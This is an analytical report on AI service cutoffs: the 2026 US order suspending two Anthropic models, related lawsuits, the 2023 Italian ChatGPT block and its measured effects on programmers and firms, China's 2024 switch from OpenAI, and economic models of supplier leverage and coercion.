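The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce authority over foreigners' remote use, including through APIs, of items already covered by the export regulations. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used against Anthropic, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

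If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to show that typing a question into a model amounts to an export, and foreign users would lose their best legal argument. Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

Commerce withdrew its order on 30 June without settling any of this. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish a control in the holding category the regulations keep for new technologies, with technical thresholds for the models it is worried about. Foreign customers would probably prefer even a strict rule to another letter, because they could check in advance whether the model they were building on was close to the thresholds.

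### Two lawsuits over lost access

The only known challenge to the June order came from an American company, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and runs it on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

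Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and that the models' output was protected informational material. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't win back the competitive position it loses during a suspension. That was a strong claim for a firm that had lost a four-day-old model less than two weeks earlier and could still use Opus 4.8. But Legion had to claim irreparable harm because American courts rarely grant an urgent injunction for losses that money could repair later.

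The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question, so the government can use the same legal theory again.

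Anthropic negotiated over the order rather than suing, although it had the most to gain from a ruling and knew the facts best. HSF Kramer concludes from this that negotiation may work faster than litigation. That is probably sound advice for suppliers, but it leaves customers relying on a company that has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with its regulator.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy because of European sanctions. Nayara sued Microsoft in India rather than suing the authorities that imposed the sanctions. This was sensible because European sanctions do not bind an Indian court, and Microsoft has a large business in India that it would not want to put at risk. Microsoft is also an American company, and Washington had not ordered the suspension, so the company had some freedom to reverse it. Microsoft restored the services within days.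 The lawsuit may have hastened that, but commercial and political pressure in India could have had the same effect.

If a Korean customer had sued Anthropic at home in June 2026, as Nayara did with Microsoft, a court in Seoul could have awarded damages, within any limits set by the contract. But it could hardly have made Anthropic restore access to Fable 5, because the company was under a US government order backed by criminal penalties. A suit in the customer's home court is therefore most useful when the supplier is free to decide whether to provide the service, as Microsoft was.

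Delay disadvantages customers in either kind of case. A customer who sent Anthropic a formal complaint on the evening Fable 5 went offline would have been less than halfway through the 45-day wait before arbitration when the model came back. Anthropic's terms let a customer ask a court for urgent relief without waiting, but the customer would again face the problem of asking a court to override a government order.

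### What a foreign state could claim

At least one foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, lost access in June. The institute, which tests frontier models, was evaluating the two systems when they went offline. As a customer or partner, such a body has the rights its agreement gives it, and standard agreements give governments no extra rights. OpenAI's standard agreement gives government customers, including foreign ones, "only those rights as are granted to all other Customers", unless the law prevents it.

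A large state can bargain for more protection than OpenAI's standard terms give, because a signed order form takes precedence over them. A finance ministry could ask for six months' notice, a refund of prepaid fees, or a payment large enough to cover a move to another supplier. These terms would be useful if the supplier chose to end service, but much less so if its government ordered the cutoff, because a company can't promise to break its own country's law. The supplier could promise to pay compensation if the law forced it to stop, but it would probably charge a lot for that promise.

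Buying from a local subsidiary doesn't protect customers from a cutoff either. Anthropic's customers in Britain and the European Economic Area contract with an Irish company under Irish law and settle disputes in Dublin, a closer and perhaps friendlier forum. But the Irish company is also a foreign person under the export regulations, so the June order applied to both the company and its customers.

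A foreign state could in principle sue the US government in an American court, as Legion did. It would have to persuade American judges to overrule their own government on national security to benefit a foreign one, and few allies would want to try. Legion's position was easier because it was an American business with American losses. If the state sued in its own courts, the case would normally fail at the outset because governments are generally immune from each other's courts for acts of this kind.

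That leaves a claim by one state against another under international law. States have no general duty to keep trading with each other, so the complaining state would need a specific promise, such as a treaty commitment to maintain access. Without one, a cutoff is unfriendly but lawful, and the affected state can protest, retaliate or negotiate.

Unlike a company, a state can change its own laws. It could require suppliers to give notice before they withdraw a service and fine those that don't, and a supplier with many customers in the country would take such a law seriously. But if Washington ordered a cutoff that broke this law, the supplier would have to choose which government to disobey. An American company with its staff, servers and headquarters in the United States would almost certainly obey Washington.

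## What users lost and how quickly they replaced it

Customers can expect little help from courts, so how much a cutoff harms them depends mostly on how quickly they find an adequate replacement. The best measurements come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in the spring of 2023. People in neighbouring countries still had access, which gave economists a comparison group.

### Italy in the spring of 2023

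*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces ChatGPT's suspension in Italy to a security flaw. On 20 March OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding that some users could see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to limit its processing of Italians' personal data, with a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales if it did not comply. OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

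Italian users lost access to their chatbot without warning, and nobody told them when the service would return. The order came from Italy's own regulator rather than from a foreign supplier or its government, but the effect on users was the same.

The findings below date from when ChatGPT was four months old, made frequent programming mistakes, and was mostly used by typing into a web page. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of losing a current model, but they are more useful as evidence of how people reacted.

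Within three weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky had a first estimate of its effect on programmers' output (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, 2023). They used data from GitHub, where programmers store and share code and every public action is dated. Their preferred measure of output was the release, a finished version of a program that other people can download. They compared the change in output among about 1,800 users in Italy with the change among 6,400 in Austria and France, from the last Monday and Tuesday before the block to the first Monday and Tuesday after it.

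Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop lasted two working days. Users without an affiliation showed no such drop, and neither did three broader measures of activity.

The 50% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italians had an affiliation, so the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing something each day.

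Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had spent those two days getting round the block, and Italian search data support this. On the first working day, searches for VPNs were about 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than estimated without the block, and they fell back over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where traffic comes from, was about 9% higher that week.

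*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper a year later and dropped its main result. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and used a broader measure of output than releases. Overall Italian output showed no significant change over the first four working days of the block. However, programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), and the daily chance of closing one fell by about a third.

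Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the explanation that ChatGPT gave wrong answers that beginners could not spot and then had to fix.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for beginners in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from two months before the block to a month after it. Italian output, counted as new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to normal afterwards. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the more experienced groups. Programmers also took up about 8% fewer new programming languages, though that estimate is barely statistically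 significant.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block studied | Five working days | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, among affiliated users only | No significant change | Output down 6.4% |
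| Newer users | No significant change | Slightly more output | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see an effect on software, which people write in cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't fully explain the difference, because they estimate a drop of about 8% in the first week alone, almost exactly the days for which the 2024 paper found no effect. The 2024 paper also mainly measures whether a person did anything at all that day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much they did, but the 2024 result changed little when counts were used as well. The two papers also define "newer" differently, since the 2024 paper's definition includes accounts up to six years old.

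The disagreement over beginners therefore remains open. On the overall effect, the longer study deserves more weight, and both papers are compatible with a fairly small average loss. Neither study had data on who had been using ChatGPT, so the averages combine users with non-users. If a third of the Italians had been using it, an average drop of 6.4% would mean a drop of about 19% among users.

Output did not recover steadily either. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, the drop shrank from 8% in the first week to 3% in the second and under 1% in the third, as one would expect if people were adapting, but rose to 7% in the fourth. Italy's Liberation Day fell on the Tuesday of that fourth week. The study adjusts for public holidays, but it couldn't adjust for people who also took the Monday off.

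Researchers disagree about which chatbots Italians could switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same July date for Bard, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right, and Italians had fewer rival chatbots than Kreitmeir and Raschky assume.

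They still had GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that ran on OpenAI's technology and that the block did not affect. To check whether people had turned to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by about 5% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. The smaller drop in the first group would be consistent with Copilot softening the loss, but the difference is well within the margin of error. People probably replaced their lost access mainly by using a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

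### Italian companies and their investors

That workaround was harder for employees of large companies, because many employers forbid VPNs on office computers. The studies of listed firms are therefore a useful check on the studies of programmers, many of whom worked for themselves.

Bertomeu and colleagues sorted Italian companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. During the block, shares in the more exposed companies did about 9% worse than those in the less exposed ones, using similar firms elsewhere in Europe as a comparison. The effect was largest among smaller and younger companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, perhaps because the large firms that dominate it gained a little when their small rivals struggled.

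Lost work can't explain a gap of 9%. A company worth fifteen times its yearly profit would lose only about half a per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors must have expected longer-lasting harm, most likely because they feared that Italy would restrict AI again. The exposed companies' share prices fit this reading, since they did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. A short cutoff can apparently do lasting damage by changing expectations, even if users replace the service within days.

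The same team's later study of financial analysts may be the best evidence on reliance from the episode. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if they had been written with AI, though none of them can have used the tool for more than a few months.

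### China after July 2024

Chinese developers had two weeks' notice of OpenAI's block, and local suppliers began competing for them on the day the news spread. Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, counted nearly ten other companies that quickly followed Alibaba in offering discounts and help switching. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* lists most of the terms, and Zhao (2024), in *断供加快自研!OpenAI限制中国用户访问,中国AI接受真正考验* ("Supply cut speeds up home-grown development"), adds Tencent's. The suppliers gave away tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use.

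| Supplier | Free allowance | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 150 million tokens, or for large customers as many as they had used at OpenAI | Advisers and up to five technical staff a day |
| Tencent | 100 million tokens for companies that moved by 31 July | Free migration tool |
| Baidu | 50 million tokens for new business customers, plus an amount matching their OpenAI use, until 25 July | Free migration tool |
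| Alibaba | 22 million tokens | Migration service |
| 01.AI | 100 yuan of credit | 50% extra on any top-up |
| SiliconFlow | 20 million tokens, and small open models free indefinitely | A large open model at 4.13 yuan per million tokens |

These token offers were less generous than they sound. At SiliconFlow's price for a large open model, Zhipu's 150 million tokens would have cost about 620 yuan ($85). That many tokens would last a hobbyist a long time but would hardly affect a company's decision. The promises to match a company's OpenAI usage were worth much more to it. Zhipu AI's *OpenAI Model Migration (Relocation Plan)* also offered heavy users up to 60% off.

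Competition gave suppliers a reason to make such offers and put developers looking for a new supplier that summer in a strong position. Dong, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, notes that a price war was already under way among China's AI companies. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (2024) reported more than 200 home-grown language models, 117 of which regulators had approved for public release.

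Switching was technically easy because several Chinese suppliers had built their APIs to accept requests in OpenAI's format. A developer could keep the same software and change the web address, the API key and the model name. Moonshot said nothing else in the code needed changing, and Baichuan promised the switch could take as little as five minutes.

Those five minutes cover only the connection. Instructions that a developer has tuned for one model often work less well with another, so someone has to rewrite them and test the product again. 01.AI offered help with adapting instructions, and Zhipu offered training. Accounts differ on whether Baidu charged for additional model training. Pandaily lists it as free among Baidu's terms, while Dong reports that Baidu charged for it, as well as for refining instructions and for custom development.

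How much quality developers gave up is harder to establish. Zhipu told developers, in a statement reported by Reuters and carried by NDTV, that its models fully matched OpenAI's range. In January it had claimed 90% of GPT-4's ability. Lu cites a Chinese technology outlet's estimate that local models could handle 80% of common uses, but could not tell how the outlet arrived at it.

iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, was more candid. By his company's account, its newest model, released at the end of June, was level with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had released that model the previous November and had since moved on to GPT-4o. Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) quotes Liu as saying "we must admit the gap". The paper is state media and was otherwise keen to play down the block, so the admission is worth something. It suggests that a developer who moved to a leading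 Chinese model went back about seven months, at a time when seven months made a noticeable difference.

Chinese suppliers were also short of computing power. In the week of the offers, Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese companies were rationing AI services because they could not get enough chips. Moonshot was warning its chatbot users that capacity might run short at peak hours while inviting OpenAI's customers to switch to its services. A fallback supplier may therefore have enough capacity for one customer but not for everyone who needs it in the same week.

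The offers don't show how many developers accepted them. Lu had heard from few customers when she wrote in July, but she found that DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service, had connected seven Chinese models to its platform by 26 June.

Many companies probably did not need to switch models. Pandaily judged the effect of the block limited because public AI services in China needed official approval, so companies that built on OpenAI's models often ran them from overseas sites, and their requests already came from a supported country. Others bought the same models through Microsoft. The block therefore mainly affected people calling OpenAI directly from inside China, who had to choose between a slightly less advanced model and an unofficial reseller.

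### June 2026

When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable on 12 June 2026, most customers could go back to Opus 4.8 without a new supplier, contract or key.

After only three days of access, few people had much to undo, and many individual users were still on a free trial. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, notes that subscribers could use Fable 5 until 22 June without spending usage credits. That period ended while the model was offline, so subscribers who had tried it for an evening or two lost most of the trial.

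Opus 4.8 was cheaper than Fable 5 and scored only a little lower on a general index of ability. Whether the difference mattered depended on the work. Someone who used the model to summarise meetings may not have noticed it. Someone with a programming problem that Fable 5 could solve and Opus 4.8 could not lost the whole benefit for that problem, however small the difference in average scores.

Some customers appeared to move to other suppliers in the weeks after Fable 5 returned, but there is little evidence connecting these moves to the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans were adopting Chinese models, among them Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. He had been using GLM-5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu, for his calendar, documents and e-mail. He moved many of his everyday tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its launch in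 July.

The reasons given were price and efficiency, and Krikorian found K3 "snappier" than Fable. Fable 5 was available again when he switched, and K3 did not exist during the shutdown, so his move can't count as a reaction to losing access. It does show that one person with ordinary office tasks can switch with little effort. Some companies may well have added a second supplier after June as insurance, but a rise in Chinese models' popularity would look much the same without that motive.

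The organisations in Project Glasswing, which used Mythos 5 for security work, had no such easy replacement. Their experience would be the most informative, but far less public information is available about them than about Italian programmers in 2023.

### Fallback, reliance and loss

In all three episodes most people replaced what they had lost within days, and for much the same reasons. They had a near substitute, and they had not yet built much around the original. A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. Suppose a service is worth v a day to a user, compared with having no such service at all. The cutoff lasts T days. The user needs s days to get a fallback working and pays a one-off cost c to do it, and the fallback lacks a share g of the original's value. The loss is then

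L = c + s × v + (T − s) × g × v

A hypothetical firm that gained $1,000 a day from Fable 5 and lost access for 19 days would have lost $19,000 with no fallback. If it switched to Opus 4.8 in half a day and found the older model a tenth less useful, it would have lost $200 in staff time for the switch, $500 during the half day without a model, and $1,850 over the remaining 18.5 days, or $2,550 in total. Most of the difference comes from switching quickly, so an identical API format or an older model on the same account can be worth more to a customer than a slightly better model that takes a month to install.

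The episodes fit this fairly well. Italians with a VPN got the same product back, so g was close to zero and they lost only the time they spent searching. Developers in Shanghai had two weeks to search before the service stopped, but those who moved to a Chinese model accepted a lasting gap in quality, so their T is indefinite.

The calculation's weakest point is that it treats v as fixed, when v rises as people come to depend on a service. An Italian programmer in April 2023 could fall back on the way he had written code in October 2022, which was only a few months out of use. Once an organisation has let staff go, stopped training new ones and redesigned its procedures around a model, it loses much more from a cutoff than it originally gained from the model. The experience of the Italian analysts suggests this, since the heavier users lost more, but they had been relying on ChatGPT for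 only months.

Finding a replacement also takes longer when many users need one at once. One firm moving to a rival supplier barely affects that supplier, but the rival might not have the computing power to serve a whole country's hospitals, banks and ministries if they all moved in the same week. Chinese suppliers were having this problem in June 2024 with far fewer new users. Estimates from individual users therefore understate the delay a state would face.

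No state has yet lost a service that it needed for its core functions and couldn't buy elsewhere. The closest case is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they went offline. The institute had no fallback, because testing other models was no substitute for testing these two. But the interruption was short, and no benefit payments or hospital appointments depended on the tests.

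We can only guess how large the loss would be for a state that relied heavily on a model and had no good substitute, because all the measurements from the three episodes come from users who had good substitutes, relied only lightly on the models, or both. The loss would clearly be larger than in these episodes. For example, if a tax authority had handed its assessments to a model that only one supplier could provide and then lost access, it would have to hire and train people to do them while the returns piled up.

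## When a supplier gains from cutting access, with and without rivals

The more a user would lose from a cutoff, the more it will give up to prevent one. A supplier can therefore profit from a user's dependence without stopping the service, by demanding a higher price or a political favour. The supplier may or may not also gain from actually stopping the service, and the presence of rivals affects that gain differently from how it affects what the supplier can demand. Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists writing about trade, printing and banking.

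### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) contrasts his view with Adam Smith's. Smith thought free trade would run "in a great number of small channels", so that no country need fear losing any one of them. Hirschman agreed that trade makes countries richer but expected some of them to depend heavily on a single partner.

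He also devised an index to measure this. Its modern form is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A country that buys equally from four suppliers scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a country with a sole supplier scores 1.

A large economy does not automatically have this kind of power. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economy's size would suggest. But they studied trade, and much of America's leverage is in finance.

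A customer can also become dependent on a partner it chose freely from many. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the machine. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can then find an excuse to pay only slightly more than that, and the owner will still be better off accepting. The owner stands to lose almost $2,000 a day because it committed first.

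The press owner can exploit the publisher too. A newspaper that can't find another press by tonight loses an edition, so the owner can credibly threaten to withdraw the press even if doing so would break the contract and a court would eventually forbid it. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. A ministry that runs a public service on a rented AI model is more like the newspaper than the book publisher.

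Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, extended the argument from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. Businesses tend to build a few large hubs because this is efficient and customers want the service that everyone else uses. A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

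To collect information through a hub or cut other countries off from it, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. With its allies, the United States had both for bank messaging. On the internet, it could collect information from American companies but had no institution that could make them cut other countries off. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to cut other countries off from AI models, though no court has decided whether it had the authority to do so.

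AI models fit the theory imperfectly. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT on its own because it needs the system other banks use, whereas a ministry's chatbot works just as well if no other ministry uses the same model. If there are several suppliers, each user can switch on its own, which makes a model supplier a weaker hub than SWIFT. But a user with only one possible supplier can't switch, even though it doesn't depend on what other users do.

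The main criticism of Farrell and Newman's theory is that controlling a hub makes coercion easier to attempt but does not guarantee success. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that American financial sanctions had not produced concessions from Iran or Venezuela. When China withheld rare-earth metal exports to pressure Japan in 2010, it weakened its own leverage in the long term. Drezner also complains that commentators now describe almost anything as "weaponized".

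His argument is less reassuring for allies. A government that controls a hub can easily use it against them, because it doesn't need other countries' help and loses little by doing so. In his account, the American measures that did work were those aimed at European allies that did business with sanctioned countries.

### How much a user would concede

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a fallback limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose access to a model is worth a = 100 a year to a state, in millions of dollars, and the state pays p = 20 for it. Without access, it would use its fallback, worth f a year after costs. The state is better off by 80 a year with access and by f without it, so the most it will concede to keep access is

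a − p − f

The state will concede up to 20 if it has a good fallback, worth 60, and up to 70 if it has a poor one, worth 10. The supplier can therefore demand three and a half times as much when the fallback is poor, even though the service and its price are the same.

Clayton and colleagues call this limit a participation constraint, meaning that the target state refuses any demand that would leave it worse off than refusing would. A government might ask for money, or it might ask the state to restrict trade with a third country, hand over a technology or change its foreign policy. The formula gives only the upper limit, and a state that bargains well will concede less.

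Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, add that this power rises steeply as a supplier nears complete control of a market. They stress the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of supply, because the extra 10% supplied by others can give a medium-sized country a workable alternative. They estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that other countries buy, which helps explain why they use finance so often for coercion.

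A standard formula from trade economics shows how steep the rise can be. Assume that buyers can partly replace one supplier's product with another's, with an elasticity of substitution of 3 (a 1% rise in one product's relative price shifts relative purchases by about 3%). If they lose suppliers who had a share s of their spending, the cost of getting the same results is multiplied by

1 / √(1 − s)

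Losing half the market raises costs by a factor of 1.4, losing 85% by 2.6 and losing 95% by 4.5. As the loss approaches 100%, costs rise without limit. By this measure, even a mediocre second supplier gives users a good deal of protection. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices, which may not hold if a whole country needs them at once.

### When the supplier keeps serving

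A supplier that cuts off a customer gives up future profit from that customer. Klein and colleagues argue that businesses rely on this incentive far more than on lawsuits. A partner has reason to behave as long as its future earnings from the relationship exceed what it could gain by cheating once. In the same spirit, suppose a supplier keeps serving a state while

w × δm / (1 − δ) + r ≥ g

Here m is the yearly profit from the state, δ is the weight the supplier puts on next year's profit relative to this year's, and w is the weight it puts on profit relative to its other aims. The loss from other customers leaving in response to the cutoff is r. The gain from the cutoff, g, might come from weakening a rival country or freeing scarce computing power for users at home.

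Suppose serving the state costs 5 a year. A firm with rivals charges 20 and earns 15, while a monopoly charges 30 and earns 25. With δ = 0.9, the weights on future years (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) add up to 9, so a yearly profit of 15 is worth 135 to a supplier that cares fully about profit. The gain from a cutoff is 150 in each case.

| | Firm with rivals | Private monopoly | State-run monopoly |
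|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit (m) | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Concern for profit (w) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value of future profit | 135 | 225 | 90 |
| Cost of other customers leaving (r) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost of a cutoff | 165 | 225 | 90 |
| Decision when g = 150 | Serves | Serves | Cuts |

The firm with rivals keeps serving the state only because its other customers might leave after a cutoff. Without that risk, a cutoff would cost it 135 and it would go ahead. The private monopoly doesn't face that risk, but it earns so much from the state that it has more to lose. Its higher price also reduces what the state can concede, from 70 to 60 with the poor fallback.

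These results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If δ falls to 0.8, future profit is worth four years of profit rather than nine, the three totals drop to 90, 100 and 40, and all three suppliers cut the state off. An impatient supplier may therefore cut access whether or not it has rivals. Anthropic had rivals in 2025 and still gave up substantial revenue by excluding Chinese-owned companies.

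### Threats without cutoffs

When a threat works, the user gives in and the service continues, so there is no cutoff to count. Clayton and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were attacking it. Britain, a US ally in the middle of a military operation, agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal rather than risk a currency crisis.

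A state might refuse to give in to the private monopoly, since carrying out the threat would cost the monopoly 225 to gain 150. But a threat that probably won't be carried out can still win concessions if the state would lose a lot. At the original price of 20, a state with the poor fallback that sees a 30% chance of the supplier acting would concede up to 0.3 × 70 = 21. A state with the good fallback would concede at most 20 even if it were certain the supplier would act.

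The monopoly can also carry out its threat more cheaply by suspending service temporarily. The formula treats a cutoff as permanent, which is reasonable if the customer can move to a rival and stay there, but a customer with no alternative will come back. If the private monopoly suspends service for next year only, it gives up 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 rather than 225. A short suspension would also bring a smaller gain, but any gain over 22.5 would make it worthwhile. The private monopoly is therefore less safe than the table suggests, especially for a state that can't go even a few weeks without the service.

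A monopoly can thus make stronger threats than a firm with rivals, even if it carries out fewer cutoffs. Research on trade fits this distinction. Clayton and colleagues' 2026 paper reports Liu and Yang's finding that two countries negotiate more when one gains power over the other. This is what one would expect if countries use such power mostly in talks, so a long period without cutoffs is weak evidence of how much users are conceding.

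### Who runs the monopoly

The two monopolies in the table have the same customer, price and profit, and they behave differently only because the state-run one gives profit less weight. This is plausible because a government can raise taxes and its ministers seldom lose office because one project earned too little. In the example, the monopoly keeps serving the customer only if it gives profit at least two-thirds of its full weight.

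A government can also threaten to withhold several things at once, while a private AI company can withhold only its own service. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. If a government can also block trade or loans worth 50 a year to the user, the most the user would concede rises from 70 to 120.

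State control can also make access more secure. A government that wants to keep an ally strong may go on serving it at a loss. If the user's friendship is worth 60 to the government that runs the monopoly, the total it loses from a cutoff rises from 90 to 150, just enough to keep the service going. But that protection depends on the particular user and on who is in office, so an election in the supplier's country could end it.

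Private ownership does not protect users either if the government can overrule the owner. Anthropic's interest in its foreign revenue did not stop the order of June 2026, because the Commerce Department, which made the decision, would not have earned that revenue. The value of w that matters to a user is that of whoever can order the cutoff. A private monopoly under a government with that power may behave much like a state-run one whenever the government chooses to intervene.

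Drezner notes that open state control has a drawback for the supplier, because countries are warier of joining networks run by a government or a state company, such as Russia's gas exporter Gazprom, than networks built by private firms. They may therefore worry less about a private AI company and grow more dependent on it, even though its government could cut them off just as easily.

### Retaliation and preparation

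The formula leaves out possible retaliation by the user. If the user could impose a loss of 60 on the government that runs the monopoly, that government would no longer gain from the cutoff. The Netherlands might manage this, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Few other countries supply anything so hard to replace. Retaliation would usually also hurt the user, which would have just lost an important service, so the supplier might not believe the threat.

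Most states would do better to prepare. A state that improves its fallback from 10 to 60 reduces the most a supplier can demand by 50 a year. If it expects the supplier to demand the maximum, it should be willing to pay up to 50 a year for a fallback it never uses. Klein and colleagues make the same point about publishers, who may keep standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having.

Such preparations limit how often a supplier can use its power. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States led China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips by cutting the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country leaves the dominant country's financial system and relies on its own, and all of them are worse off. The dominant country can do better by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries will then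 stay.

That argument for restraint depends on other countries being able to build an alternative. A supplier has less reason to limit its demands on a state that can't build a useful fallback at any realistic price, since that state will stay a customer anyway.

Preparation can also shorten the relationship that protects the user. Klein and colleagues note that the incentive to behave breaks down if both sides know when the relationship will end, because the supplier has no future business to lose in the last period. Suppose a state announces that its own model will replace the foreign one in two years. A year later, even the private monopoly has only one more year's profit to lose, valued in advance at 22.5 instead of 225. The state might be wiser to finish its fallback before announcing a departure date.

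### Mistakes about the other side

If both sides knew all these numbers, the supplier would demand no more than the user was willing to give, and bargaining would never end in a cutoff. Similarly, in Klein and colleagues' model, one side breaks an agreement unexpectedly only if the two sides estimate the cheater's gain differently.

But a supplier can easily misjudge the value of a state's fallback. Suppose it believes the fallback is worth 30, so that the state would concede up to 50, and demands 45. If the fallback is really worth 50, the state will concede at most 30, so it will refuse. The supplier must then cut the state off or show that its threats are empty. Both sides would have preferred a concession of 25.

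Metered access helps the supplier somewhat with this estimate, because the bills show how much the customer uses the service and whether use is growing. They don't show how good the customer's fallback is. The customer has an incentive to exaggerate its quality, so the supplier may not believe even a truthful answer.

Circumstances can also change after the two sides reach a deal. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected, and General Motors found the price intolerable. It bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. This is Klein and colleagues' account. Ronald Coase, the economist whose work they built on, later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors. Either way, a state that depends on a foreign AI supplier can rarely resolve a dispute over terms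 by buying the company.

### Cutoffs driven by fear of misuse

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint, and the search for other suppliers that followed as the reaction the theory predicts. They also cite the French president's public warning that Europe could not rely on AI that might disappear overnight.

The order fits the theory's account of how such power works, since a government used its legal authority over a company on which much of the world depended, but it fits the bargaining part poorly. The US government said it was concerned that foreign users, or people who got access through them, would misuse the models, and it asked foreign customers for nothing in return for access. A ministry in Paris could not have kept Fable 5 by offering a concession, whether its fallback was worth 10 or 60.

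In such a case, g is the harm that officials expect a cutoff to prevent. If they think there is a 1% chance of damage worth 20,000 ($20 billion), g is 200. This exceeds the 165 that a cutoff would cost the firm with rivals, but not the 225 it would cost the private monopoly. If they think the chance is 2%, g is 400, which exceeds every total in the table. Their estimate can double in an afternoon after an alarming report and fall just as quickly once the supplier fixes the flaw, so cutoffs of this kind are sudden and may be short.

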